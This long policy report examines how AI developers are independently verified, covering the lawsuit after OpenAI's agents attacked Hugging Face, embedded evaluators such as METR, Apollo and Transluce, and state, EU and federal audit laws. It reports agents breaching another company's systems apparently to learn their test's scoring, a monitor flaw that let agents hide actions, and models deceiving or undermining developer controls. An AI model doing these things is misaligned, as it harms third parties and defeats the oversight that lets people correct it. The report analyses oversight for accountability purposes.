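OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. KION reports that Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed problems with their agents, which supports his point about other developers. But this doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own tests. If other developers made the same assurances and had the same failures, the state might have a case against them too.

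The suit could also discourage other developers from counting their own incidents. OpenAI told the state about more than 80 incidents, and the state put the figure in its complaint. A developer that had never investigated its old test logs would have had no figure to give. The admission seems to have left OpenAI worse off than silence would have, which is the wrong incentive for self-reporting. The state could fairly reply that OpenAI gave investigators the number but withheld the details, which is far from full disclosure. A court could recognise the difference by imposing lower penalties for incidents that a developer found and promptly disclosed, and higher ones for those it kept from the people affected.

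## What can the outside evaluators now placed inside AI developers see and say?

Outside evaluators have begun working inside AI developers, where they can examine unreleased models, internal code and training records. They have found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. But the developers largely decide what evaluators may examine and can remove evidence from the evaluators' reports. In December 2026, one group complained that OpenAI was giving it much less access than it had expected.

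### Three investigators and 70,000 messages

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do and what risks they pose, and the third for Redwood Research, another nonprofit. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it may not be the most sympathetic observer.)

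METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators couldn't have read them all in six days, since even at ten hours a day each and 30 seconds per item, they would have got through only 21,600. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and warned in their report that these have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out important details. He also said researchers lack good ways to understand what AI agents are doing, and why, when many of them work together.

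These limits affect some findings more than others. A computer can count messages reliably, but conclusions about motive depend on interpreting what the agents wrote, so poor judgment affects them most. METR, for example, concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to find out how their test was scored, not to steal the answers.

People can check an AI reader by rereading a random sample of what it read, but this works badly for rare messages. Suppose 20 of the 70,000 messages discussed how to avoid OpenAI's monitors. A random sample of 300 would have about an 8% chance of including any of them. The sample would show how often the AI reader made ordinary mistakes, but the investigators could still miss the few messages that mattered most.

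### A test of OpenAI's monitors

METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between July 21 and August 11. The researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the building.

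In three weeks the outside evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. This is good evidence that outsiders with access to a developer's code can find problems its own staff have missed. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the patches.

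OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose those redactions independently. Some secrecy was justified because a full description of how to evade a monitor would help people do it. But readers who don't know where information is missing can't judge how much the omissions matter. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

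### The pledges of September 2026

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much deeper access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to having them without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised the same for OpenAI. He said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

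"Employee-like access" is more specific than "adequate safeguards", but it is still vague. An engineer who trains models can see much more than a salesperson, and the company may keep its most sensitive projects from both. But almost any employee can talk to a colleague about work without asking the company first, and can read some of what colleagues write to each other. An evaluator who can do neither doesn't have employee-like access in any ordinary sense.

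METR has also had deep access at Anthropic. In November 2026 it published a report on how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's research. It estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from about 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research.

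Anthropic had a commercial interest in keeping some of this evidence private, and it redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR told readers that the missing material included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. That warning is an improvement on the summer's arrangement at OpenAI, because readers know they are relying on METR's judgment, but they still can't check it. For example, METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but an outside economist who suspected METR had overlooked one couldn't find out from the public version.

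Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared her colleagues' findings in the report with Anthropic's safety framework and thought that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This was her interpretation, and Anthropic wrote the policy and can interpret it for itself. But an outsider could hardly have made the comparison if METR had seen only what Anthropic normally publishes.

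### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, the day California filed its lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, which it calls "embedded assessors", in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company said the work also supported its commitments under a White House accord it signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Three of the groups are mainly assessing alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Apollo Research is looking for models that secretly work against their developer. METR is studying the results of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for doing well. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking the tests OpenAI uses to detect bad behaviour. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting the calculations inside AI models, is helping OpenAI monitor and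 correct its training.

| Evaluator | Question | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, including copies saved during training; training data, test results and monitoring records |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Saved copies of the model, and training, test and monitoring records from that run |
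| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts of earlier runs and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What is going wrong inside a model during training, and how can OpenAI fix it? | Internal models and systems, including signals from inside a model as it trains |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run. But as Mother Jones points out, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be narrower than one METR had proposed in October. The work also starts with a single run, so it might not cover an attack on another company by a model from a different run. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitors.

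Goodfire's job is less like verification. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Its work could make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more than any of the other three assessments, but a consultant who helps the company fix a problem may not be able to tell the public whether the company kept its promises.

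Goodfire's business interests are another reason for caution. OpenAI discussed buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. That was over four times its valuation in February. Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Turning down that much money shows some independence, but Goodfire presumably still wants to keep OpenAI as a customer.

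Apollo Research and Transluce have disclosed more about the terms of their work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* both call it a pilot.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access to OpenAI staff | Only people OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names | Only researchers OpenAI has approved |
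| Redaction | OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Two reports, with restrictions on using what employees say | One report, covering only released models |
| What it can say about the limits | What it couldn't assess, how redactions affected its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how its restrictions affected the conclusions |

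Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest risks. AI companies worry that evaluators might take secrets to a rival, so some screening is reasonable. But OpenAI both picked the evaluators and can turn away their staff, whereas prosecutors have the final say over who serves as a settlement monitor.

### Models the public can't read about

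Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can read the model's raw "chain of thought", the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. This reasoning may reveal a plan to deceive that is not visible in the answer. But the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models.

Suppose Transluce tests three released models and one internal model. The released models deceive the user in 1% of tests, and the internal one in 20%. In its public report, Transluce could give the 1% figure and say that it wasn't free to discuss internal models. The report would be true but would leave out the most important result. This gap is serious because one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and because developers tend to use their most capable models internally before they sell them.

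OpenAI has legitimate reasons for the restriction. Competitors could learn from test results what it is building and how well the work is going. A bad result on an early version may also give an unfair picture of the finished product, since testing is meant to find such problems before release. But a developer could publish the rate of deception without revealing how it built the model, so it can protect trade secrets without withholding every result.

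Transluce will still give its complete, unredacted findings, including the internal results, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In the example, the committee would see both the 1% and the 20% and could press managers to act. That is better than sending the report only to the team whose tests Transluce is assessing. But the Foundation is a defendant in California's lawsuit, so its directors have good reason to want to know about problems and some reason not to publicise them.

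Transluce can also take disagreements directly to this committee, though it would normally start with its contact at OpenAI and then try the company's executives. Like a compliance officer's access to the board, this puts some pressure on managers, who know that if they refuse access to an embarrassing record, a director may ask why.

### What employees can tell an evaluator

Evaluators need to talk to employees to learn which records to ask for. An engineer might mention that a monitor was off for a weekend in October. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo established it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

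This rule has some merit. The engineer may have misremembered the date or misunderstood a planned test, and OpenAI should have a chance to correct the mistake. The company also has more to lose if it signs a statement that turns out to be false. Apollo may still be able to prove the engineer right if it can get the monitoring records for that weekend.

But Apollo can examine only the models and periods that it and OpenAI have agreed on. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, says OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. If October is outside the agreed period, Apollo could not independently prove that the monitor was off and would have to ask for an attestation from OpenAI, the company whose failure it wanted to report.

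The request could also expose the engineer. If OpenAI has approved only three people who know about that monitor, its managers can probably guess who mentioned it. The risk is greater for employees who aren't on the approved list, because NPR reports that if one of them approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Carnival's employees seemed willing to talk to Solow partly because he protected their identities. An OpenAI employee who wanted similar protection would need another way to raise concerns.

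Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, who she said help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the groups could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

Engineers probably describe failures more frankly on Slack than in documents meant for an evaluator, much as staff at the Upper Big Branch mine did in their production books. But the messages will also include personal matters, legal advice and plans unrelated to safety. OpenAI can fairly refuse to show outsiders every message and still let evaluators see some of them.

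OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't yet on the approved list, and that they have a way to get a statement from the company about things they learn informally. These options make the rules more flexible, but evaluators still have to tell OpenAI whom they want to speak to or what they have heard.

### Can an evaluator afford to criticise its host?

Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, which is covering only the cost of computing, equipment and temporary workspace. This avoids the most obvious problem with Gujarat's pollution auditors, whose income depended on the plants they inspected.

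An evaluator can still depend on a developer for future access, though. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce also hopes to place evaluators inside more AI developers. A very critical report could make OpenAI less willing to invite Transluce back and discourage other companies from inviting it. An auditor in Gujarat could at least look for other work among thousands of plants, whereas there are only a few frontier AI developers.

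An evaluator also has a reputation to protect. Transluce's approval would be of little use to OpenAI if people thought it approved everything, and a weak report could embarrass Transluce badly if a serious failure later came to light. The right to list refused requests helps too. If Transluce asked for ten sets of records and OpenAI refused six, readers could see that the evaluators had examined less than half of what they wanted, and could trust a favourable conclusion less.

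Such a list is useful only if it is specific. Almost every evaluator can truthfully write that restrictions may have affected its conclusions, so readers will soon ignore that sentence. They would learn much more from a statement that OpenAI refused to provide the alert records for a particular month. OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact nonpublic details like this, and the evaluators might then have to choose between giving a vague warning and arguing with the company.

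### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. This statement is stronger evidence than the critics' complaints, because Transluce agreed to the terms and has an interest in the pilot looking worthwhile. Apollo called its own pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights, which suggests that those rights don't exist yet.

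OpenAI says evaluators can use some of the same internal resources as its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time.

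A six-week pilot with a small team may be a sensible way to find out which security rules work, and no law required OpenAI to let Transluce in. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why the evaluators have less access than employees, because OpenAI already knows what its employees can see. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible groups when nobody forced it to, but he doesn't think the agreements meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord without mentioning the earlier and much stronger pledge.

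Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each group. Some differences are reasonable, since Goodfire needs to see inside a model while it trains and Transluce needs transcripts of old tests. It is harder to see a technical reason for letting only some evaluators interview staff. The variation also makes the reports harder to compare. If Apollo finds a problem that METR doesn't, readers will have to work out whether METR looked for it and found nothing or lacked the relevant records.

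### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo's assessment tests four claims: that training didn't encourage models to undermine their controls, that strong tests don't provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. These claims are unusually well suited to verification. For example, a single attempt in OpenAI's internal records would disprove the third.

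If a model tries to undermine its controls once in every 10,000 tasks, Apollo would need to examine about 30,000 random tasks to have a 95% chance of catching an attempt. Even then, Apollo would learn only about the model and period it sampled.

In early December Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI now interpreted its full scope as "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

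The two sides may partly be talking about different stages of Apollo's work. OpenAI's November announcement divided the work into two stages, and OpenAI could have been describing only the first when Meinke took it to mean both. But even for the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour, which is considerably more than one part of one model's training. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo might be able to say something about the first claim but would have almost no evidence on whether models had misbehaved during internal use.

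The dispute does show that Apollo's right to discuss the limits of its work has some value. The public learned about the problem within three weeks of the announcement, while there was still time to fix it. The researchers who tested OpenAI's monitors in the summer had much less freedom to explain what was missing from their published summary.

Carnival also tried to narrow its monitor's task once he had the job, and prosecutors and Judge Seitz settled the dispute. Apollo has no judge to turn to, so if it can't persuade OpenAI to widen its access, it can publish a report that leaves questions unanswered or withdraw.

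## Who can compel an AI developer to submit to verification?

OpenAI could limit what Apollo examined because no law gave Apollo a right of access. Governments have more power over AI developers, but most of the laws passed so far only make developers describe their own safety work. Illinois goes further and will require large developers to hire an outside auditor from 2028. The European Commission can demand access to a model itself, a power that no US state law on frontier AI gives regulators.

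| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Who receives the results | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
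| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same developers | Framework, 72-hour incident reports and a yearly outside audit | The public; the emergency agency; the attorney general | Incident reports January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
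| California SB 813 | Auditors who want the state's approval | Meet the state's criteria | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by January 2028 | Loss of approval |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits compliance with state law on AI | Register and stay independent | Government Operations Agency | January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, give access on request | The Commission's AI Office | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

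### Publishing a safety framework

California's SB 53 was the first US law of this kind, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which was previously voluntary, and to follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. The law forbids them to make materially false statements about their compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

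New York and Illinois have since copied most of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template.

These laws let a state enforce a developer's precise promises, but the developer still writes them. For example, a developer must describe how it decides that a model is dangerous, but it can set the threshold so high that none of its models ever reaches it.

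The revenue test creates a different gap, because a company that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing could train one of the world's most capable models and avoid the heavier duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state originally defined a large developer by computing power and switched to revenue in the act's final version.

The EU's AI Act covers more models because its threshold for computing power is a tenth of the American one and it has no revenue test. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter must write a framework and send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the European market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A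 company that refuses must still obey the act and persuade the Commission that its own methods of complying are good enough.

The maximum fines are very different too. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum would be $600 million. The first fine in New York or Illinois could be at most $1 million, which the same company earns in about 26 minutes. If skipping a safety test let that company release a profitable model a week earlier, the American fine wouldn't deter it even if it was certain to get caught, though bad publicity might.

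### Reporting incidents

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York gives them 72 hours (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois also allows 72 hours, but developers there must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A shorter deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lists four kinds of incident. Two are the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model, and both count only if someone is hurt or killed. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The last is a model deceiving its developer to get around the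 developer's controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

California's nearly identical definition didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, so the Illinois law probably wouldn't have either. The 72 hours also start only when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and OpenAI reached that point after Hugging Face contacted it.

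The European code is broader. Developers who sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category is much closer to what happened at Hugging Face, although it is less clear how the rules apply to a model that the developer hasn't yet released in Europe.

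Illinois keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2029. The public therefore won't be able to compare the incidents a developer reported with those that victims discovered. State officials will be able to make that comparison, because members of the public can also report incidents to the state. New York is setting up a similar channel, according to IRMI.

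Developers must also send Illinois a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The requirement covers the models that Transluce can test at OpenAI but can't write about publicly. However, developers write these summaries themselves and can propose a different schedule.

Employees may be a better source of information. The Illinois law protects staff who tell the authorities about a serious danger or a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. These protections apply to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a monitor was off would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

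### Admitting an auditor

Illinois requires an outside audit, while California and New York do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The bill containing this requirement passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

From January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law on frameworks and model reports, describes any material departures from it, and assesses the company's internal controls. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the audit doesn't directly test whether the company reported every incident it should have.

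The auditor has a legal right to all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. This is a big improvement on the pilots at OpenAI, where access depends on what the company agrees to. But the legal right covers only materials, not interviews with employees, who often know which materials to ask for.

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But a developer that dislikes a report can still hire someone else the next year, which was the main problem with Gujarat's old pollution audits. The state doesn't assign auditors at random, approve the developer's choice or have anyone repeat the auditor's tests.

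The developer, not the auditor, then sends the report to the state. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. This law entitles even the attorney general only to a redacted version, though a subpoena might produce the rest. A settlement monitor, by contrast, can report problems directly to prosecutors.

A developer that refused an audit would risk a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A thorough audit might cost more than the fine, but the company would be openly breaking the law, and few large companies want to explain that to their customers and investors.

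California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires an audit. Under SB 813, the state will set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and approve auditors that meet them. The bill's text states that no developer has to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework.

SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit that followed one of the standards, though the audit doesn't settle the case. A developer expecting lawsuits might think this worth paying for. It might also look for the easiest audit that meets the standard, so how rigorous the audits are depends heavily on how strict the state's criteria are.

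AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 2029, they must register before selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws. Under the rules, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't check systems they helped to build, and must tell the client what they couldn't assess and what evidence was missing. They also can't assign anyone who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit in the previous year.

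Auditors can't negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit, but they can take one as soon as it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. The Justice Department requires a waiting period for settlement monitors.

### Opening a model to officials

The European Commission has the closest thing to a resident inspector's right of entry. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough to show whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate the model. The Commission can also use this power to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel.

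The Commission can ask for access to a model through its API or other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. If the evaluation finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it, and can restrict the model or take it off the European market.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by. Article 92 lets it examine a model, but doesn't provide for unannounced visits to a developer's offices. An evaluator could find that a model is capable of attacking other computers but not learn that it already did so in a test last month. To find that out, the Commission would have to know that the right records exist and ask for them under Article 91.

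The act leaves the details of access to further rules, which the Commission drafted in 2026. These details matter because evaluators who get only the version of a model that customers use will mostly learn how well its safeguards work. To find out what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards, they need a version without them. They also need enough time and computing power to run demanding tests, and some protection against a developer supplying a slightly different model from the one it sells.

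### What the US federal government has done

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

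The accord is voluntary, and its promise of an outside auditor leaves most of the important details undefined. There is no agreed standard for such an audit, so a company could say it had kept the promise whether it paid an accounting firm to confirm that it has a written policy on dangerous models or let specialists search its training records for signs of misbehaviour. It also matters who reads the auditor's report and what happens if the report is bad. A signatory that ignores the accord faces no penalty under it, but might still face a suit like California's against OpenAI if it falsely told the public that it had complied.

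The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would make audits compulsory nationwide. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with other members on July 23, 2026. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists its main requirements as model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors took the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

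Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government would license competing verifiers and could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable. The verifiers would judge whether a developer had adequately mitigated catastrophic risk, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has campaigned for this model. A developer that followed a weak framework could therefore fail, whereas in Illinois such a developer can pass its audit. But "adequate" is a matter of judgement, and if developers choose their own verifier, they may prefer a lenient one. The threat of losing a licence would counter this only if the government could find bad audits before a disaster revealed them.

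Fathom also wants the bill to let the government press companies to fix weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for new language on containing AI systems and for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audits but not everything else in the bill.

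If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new majority seems eager to investigate technology companies, but that it is unclear what form its work on AI will take and the states may move faster.

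An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026, that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the AI industry, and Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The agency can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions under oath without first accusing anyone, so an inquiry is itself a form of compulsory verification. But it investigates unfair and deceptive business practices, not AI safety as such, and it usually keeps what it learns confidential unless it brings a case.

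### How could a developer end up with a monitor?

All these laws check developers through reports, yearly audits or occasional evaluations. An independent monitor could stay at a developer for years, and there are three main ways to impose one.

A judge can appoint a monitor as part of a civil injunction, which orders a company to do something or stop doing it. The plaintiff normally has to prove first that the company broke the law and that an injunction is needed to prevent further violations. In 2013, after a trial, a federal judge found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices, and she appointed a monitor over the company's objections. Apple then fought the monitor over his fees and his access to executives. In California's suit against OpenAI, the state's Unfair Competition Law allows the judge to make whatever orders are necessary to prevent further violations,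 which could include appointing a monitor. But the state would first have to win the case, or convince the judge early on that it was likely to win.

A consent order is quicker because the government doesn't have to prove its claim. The claim only has to be plausible, and the company has to agree to the order. Facebook's privacy assessments came from such an order, and the Federal Trade Commission could seek similar terms from an AI developer if its inquiry finds that the company misled people about safety. A company may agree in order to avoid a trial that would make embarrassing documents public. It can also bargain over the terms, and Facebook's first order shows how much a company can gain by defining what its assessor checks.

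The third way is a criminal sentence, but the necessary conviction would be difficult to get at present. The state laws on frontier AI impose civil penalties, so a developer doesn't commit a crime just by breaking its own framework. Prosecutors would need to charge another offence, such as defrauding investors with false test results. Breaking into someone's computer is a crime, but it would be hard to prove that a company intended an attack its staff didn't know about. Prosecutors could instead file a charge and offer a deferred prosecution agreement that requires a monitor, but they would still need a case strong enough to make the company accept.

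The FRONTIER Act might make this route more realistic. Boeing's criminal case was about misleading the FAA, not about building a dangerous aircraft. If developers had to report to a federal agency, an employee who knowingly lied in a report could be committing a similar crime, and the company could be liable for it.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained binding safety conditions from OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to restructure so that it could raise money more easily. Both officials oversee the use of charitable assets and could have sued to stop the restructuring. They agreed not to object, and OpenAI accepted their conditions in return.

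The conditions require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety, and also strengthen the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, announced in October 2025 that the committee would oversee the company's safety practices and could halt the release of a model. The committee's chair can observe the company's board meetings but can't be a board member. OpenAI must also tell Jennings's office in advance about significant changes to its governance.

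This is the closest thing any AI developer has to a monitorship, though it is still far from one. The committee can stop a release, which no settlement monitor can do. But its members are directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, and the conditions didn't place an outsider in the company to tell the two states whether the committee was doing its job. A year later, California had to use a subpoena to ask about OpenAI's incidents.

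The two states also had unusual leverage, because a developer that has always been an ordinary company doesn't need an attorney general's permission to raise money. Governments may have similar leverage when a developer wants to merge with a competitor or sell to a public agency. Volkswagen, for example, accepted a second auditor to protect its eligibility for US government contracts.

### Should verification be compulsory?

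The main argument for making verification compulsory is that developers with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer for it. A developer that does invite an evaluator can also narrow the work when it becomes uncomfortable. Volunteering also puts a company at a disadvantage, because an audit might delay its release by three weeks while competitors that refuse audits lose no time. A law that applies to all developers removes most of that disadvantage, which may be one reason OpenAI supports compulsory audits.

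Critics reply that nobody yet knows how to do these audits well. In 2025 industry opponents of AB 1405 told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that AI auditing was still developing and could be costly. They have a point, because Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and none exist for judging whether a model will try to deceive its developer. A premature requirement could produce many reassuring reports that mean very little, as happened with Facebook.

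This objection applies more strongly to some audits than to others. An auditor doesn't need a new science to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether its monitors were on in October. Those are questions about records, and auditors have long answered similar ones. It makes sense to require these checks now and be more careful about asking auditors to certify that a model is safe. Illinois mostly does this, and its 2028 start date gives auditors some time to prepare.

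Security is a harder problem, because every additional person who can see a developer's code or weights is someone a foreign government could bribe or hack. Illinois therefore lets developers require auditors to work on site and limit what they write down or copy. Such rules are reasonable for model weights, but a developer could also use them to make an audit ineffective. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on AI tools, and they would have missed almost everything if they had been confined to a locked room with only a notepad. A sensible compromise is to let auditors run their own analysis on the developer's secure computers and take away only the results.

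The cost to smaller companies is less of a concern under existing laws. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of the revenue of a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share from the leading companies. In Illinois, developers below the threshold that train frontier models must still publish basic information and report critical incidents, but they don't need an audit, and the law's main fines apply only to large developers. Cost would become a much more serious objection if a legislature lowered the threshold or applied the same rules to every company that builds a product on someone else's model.

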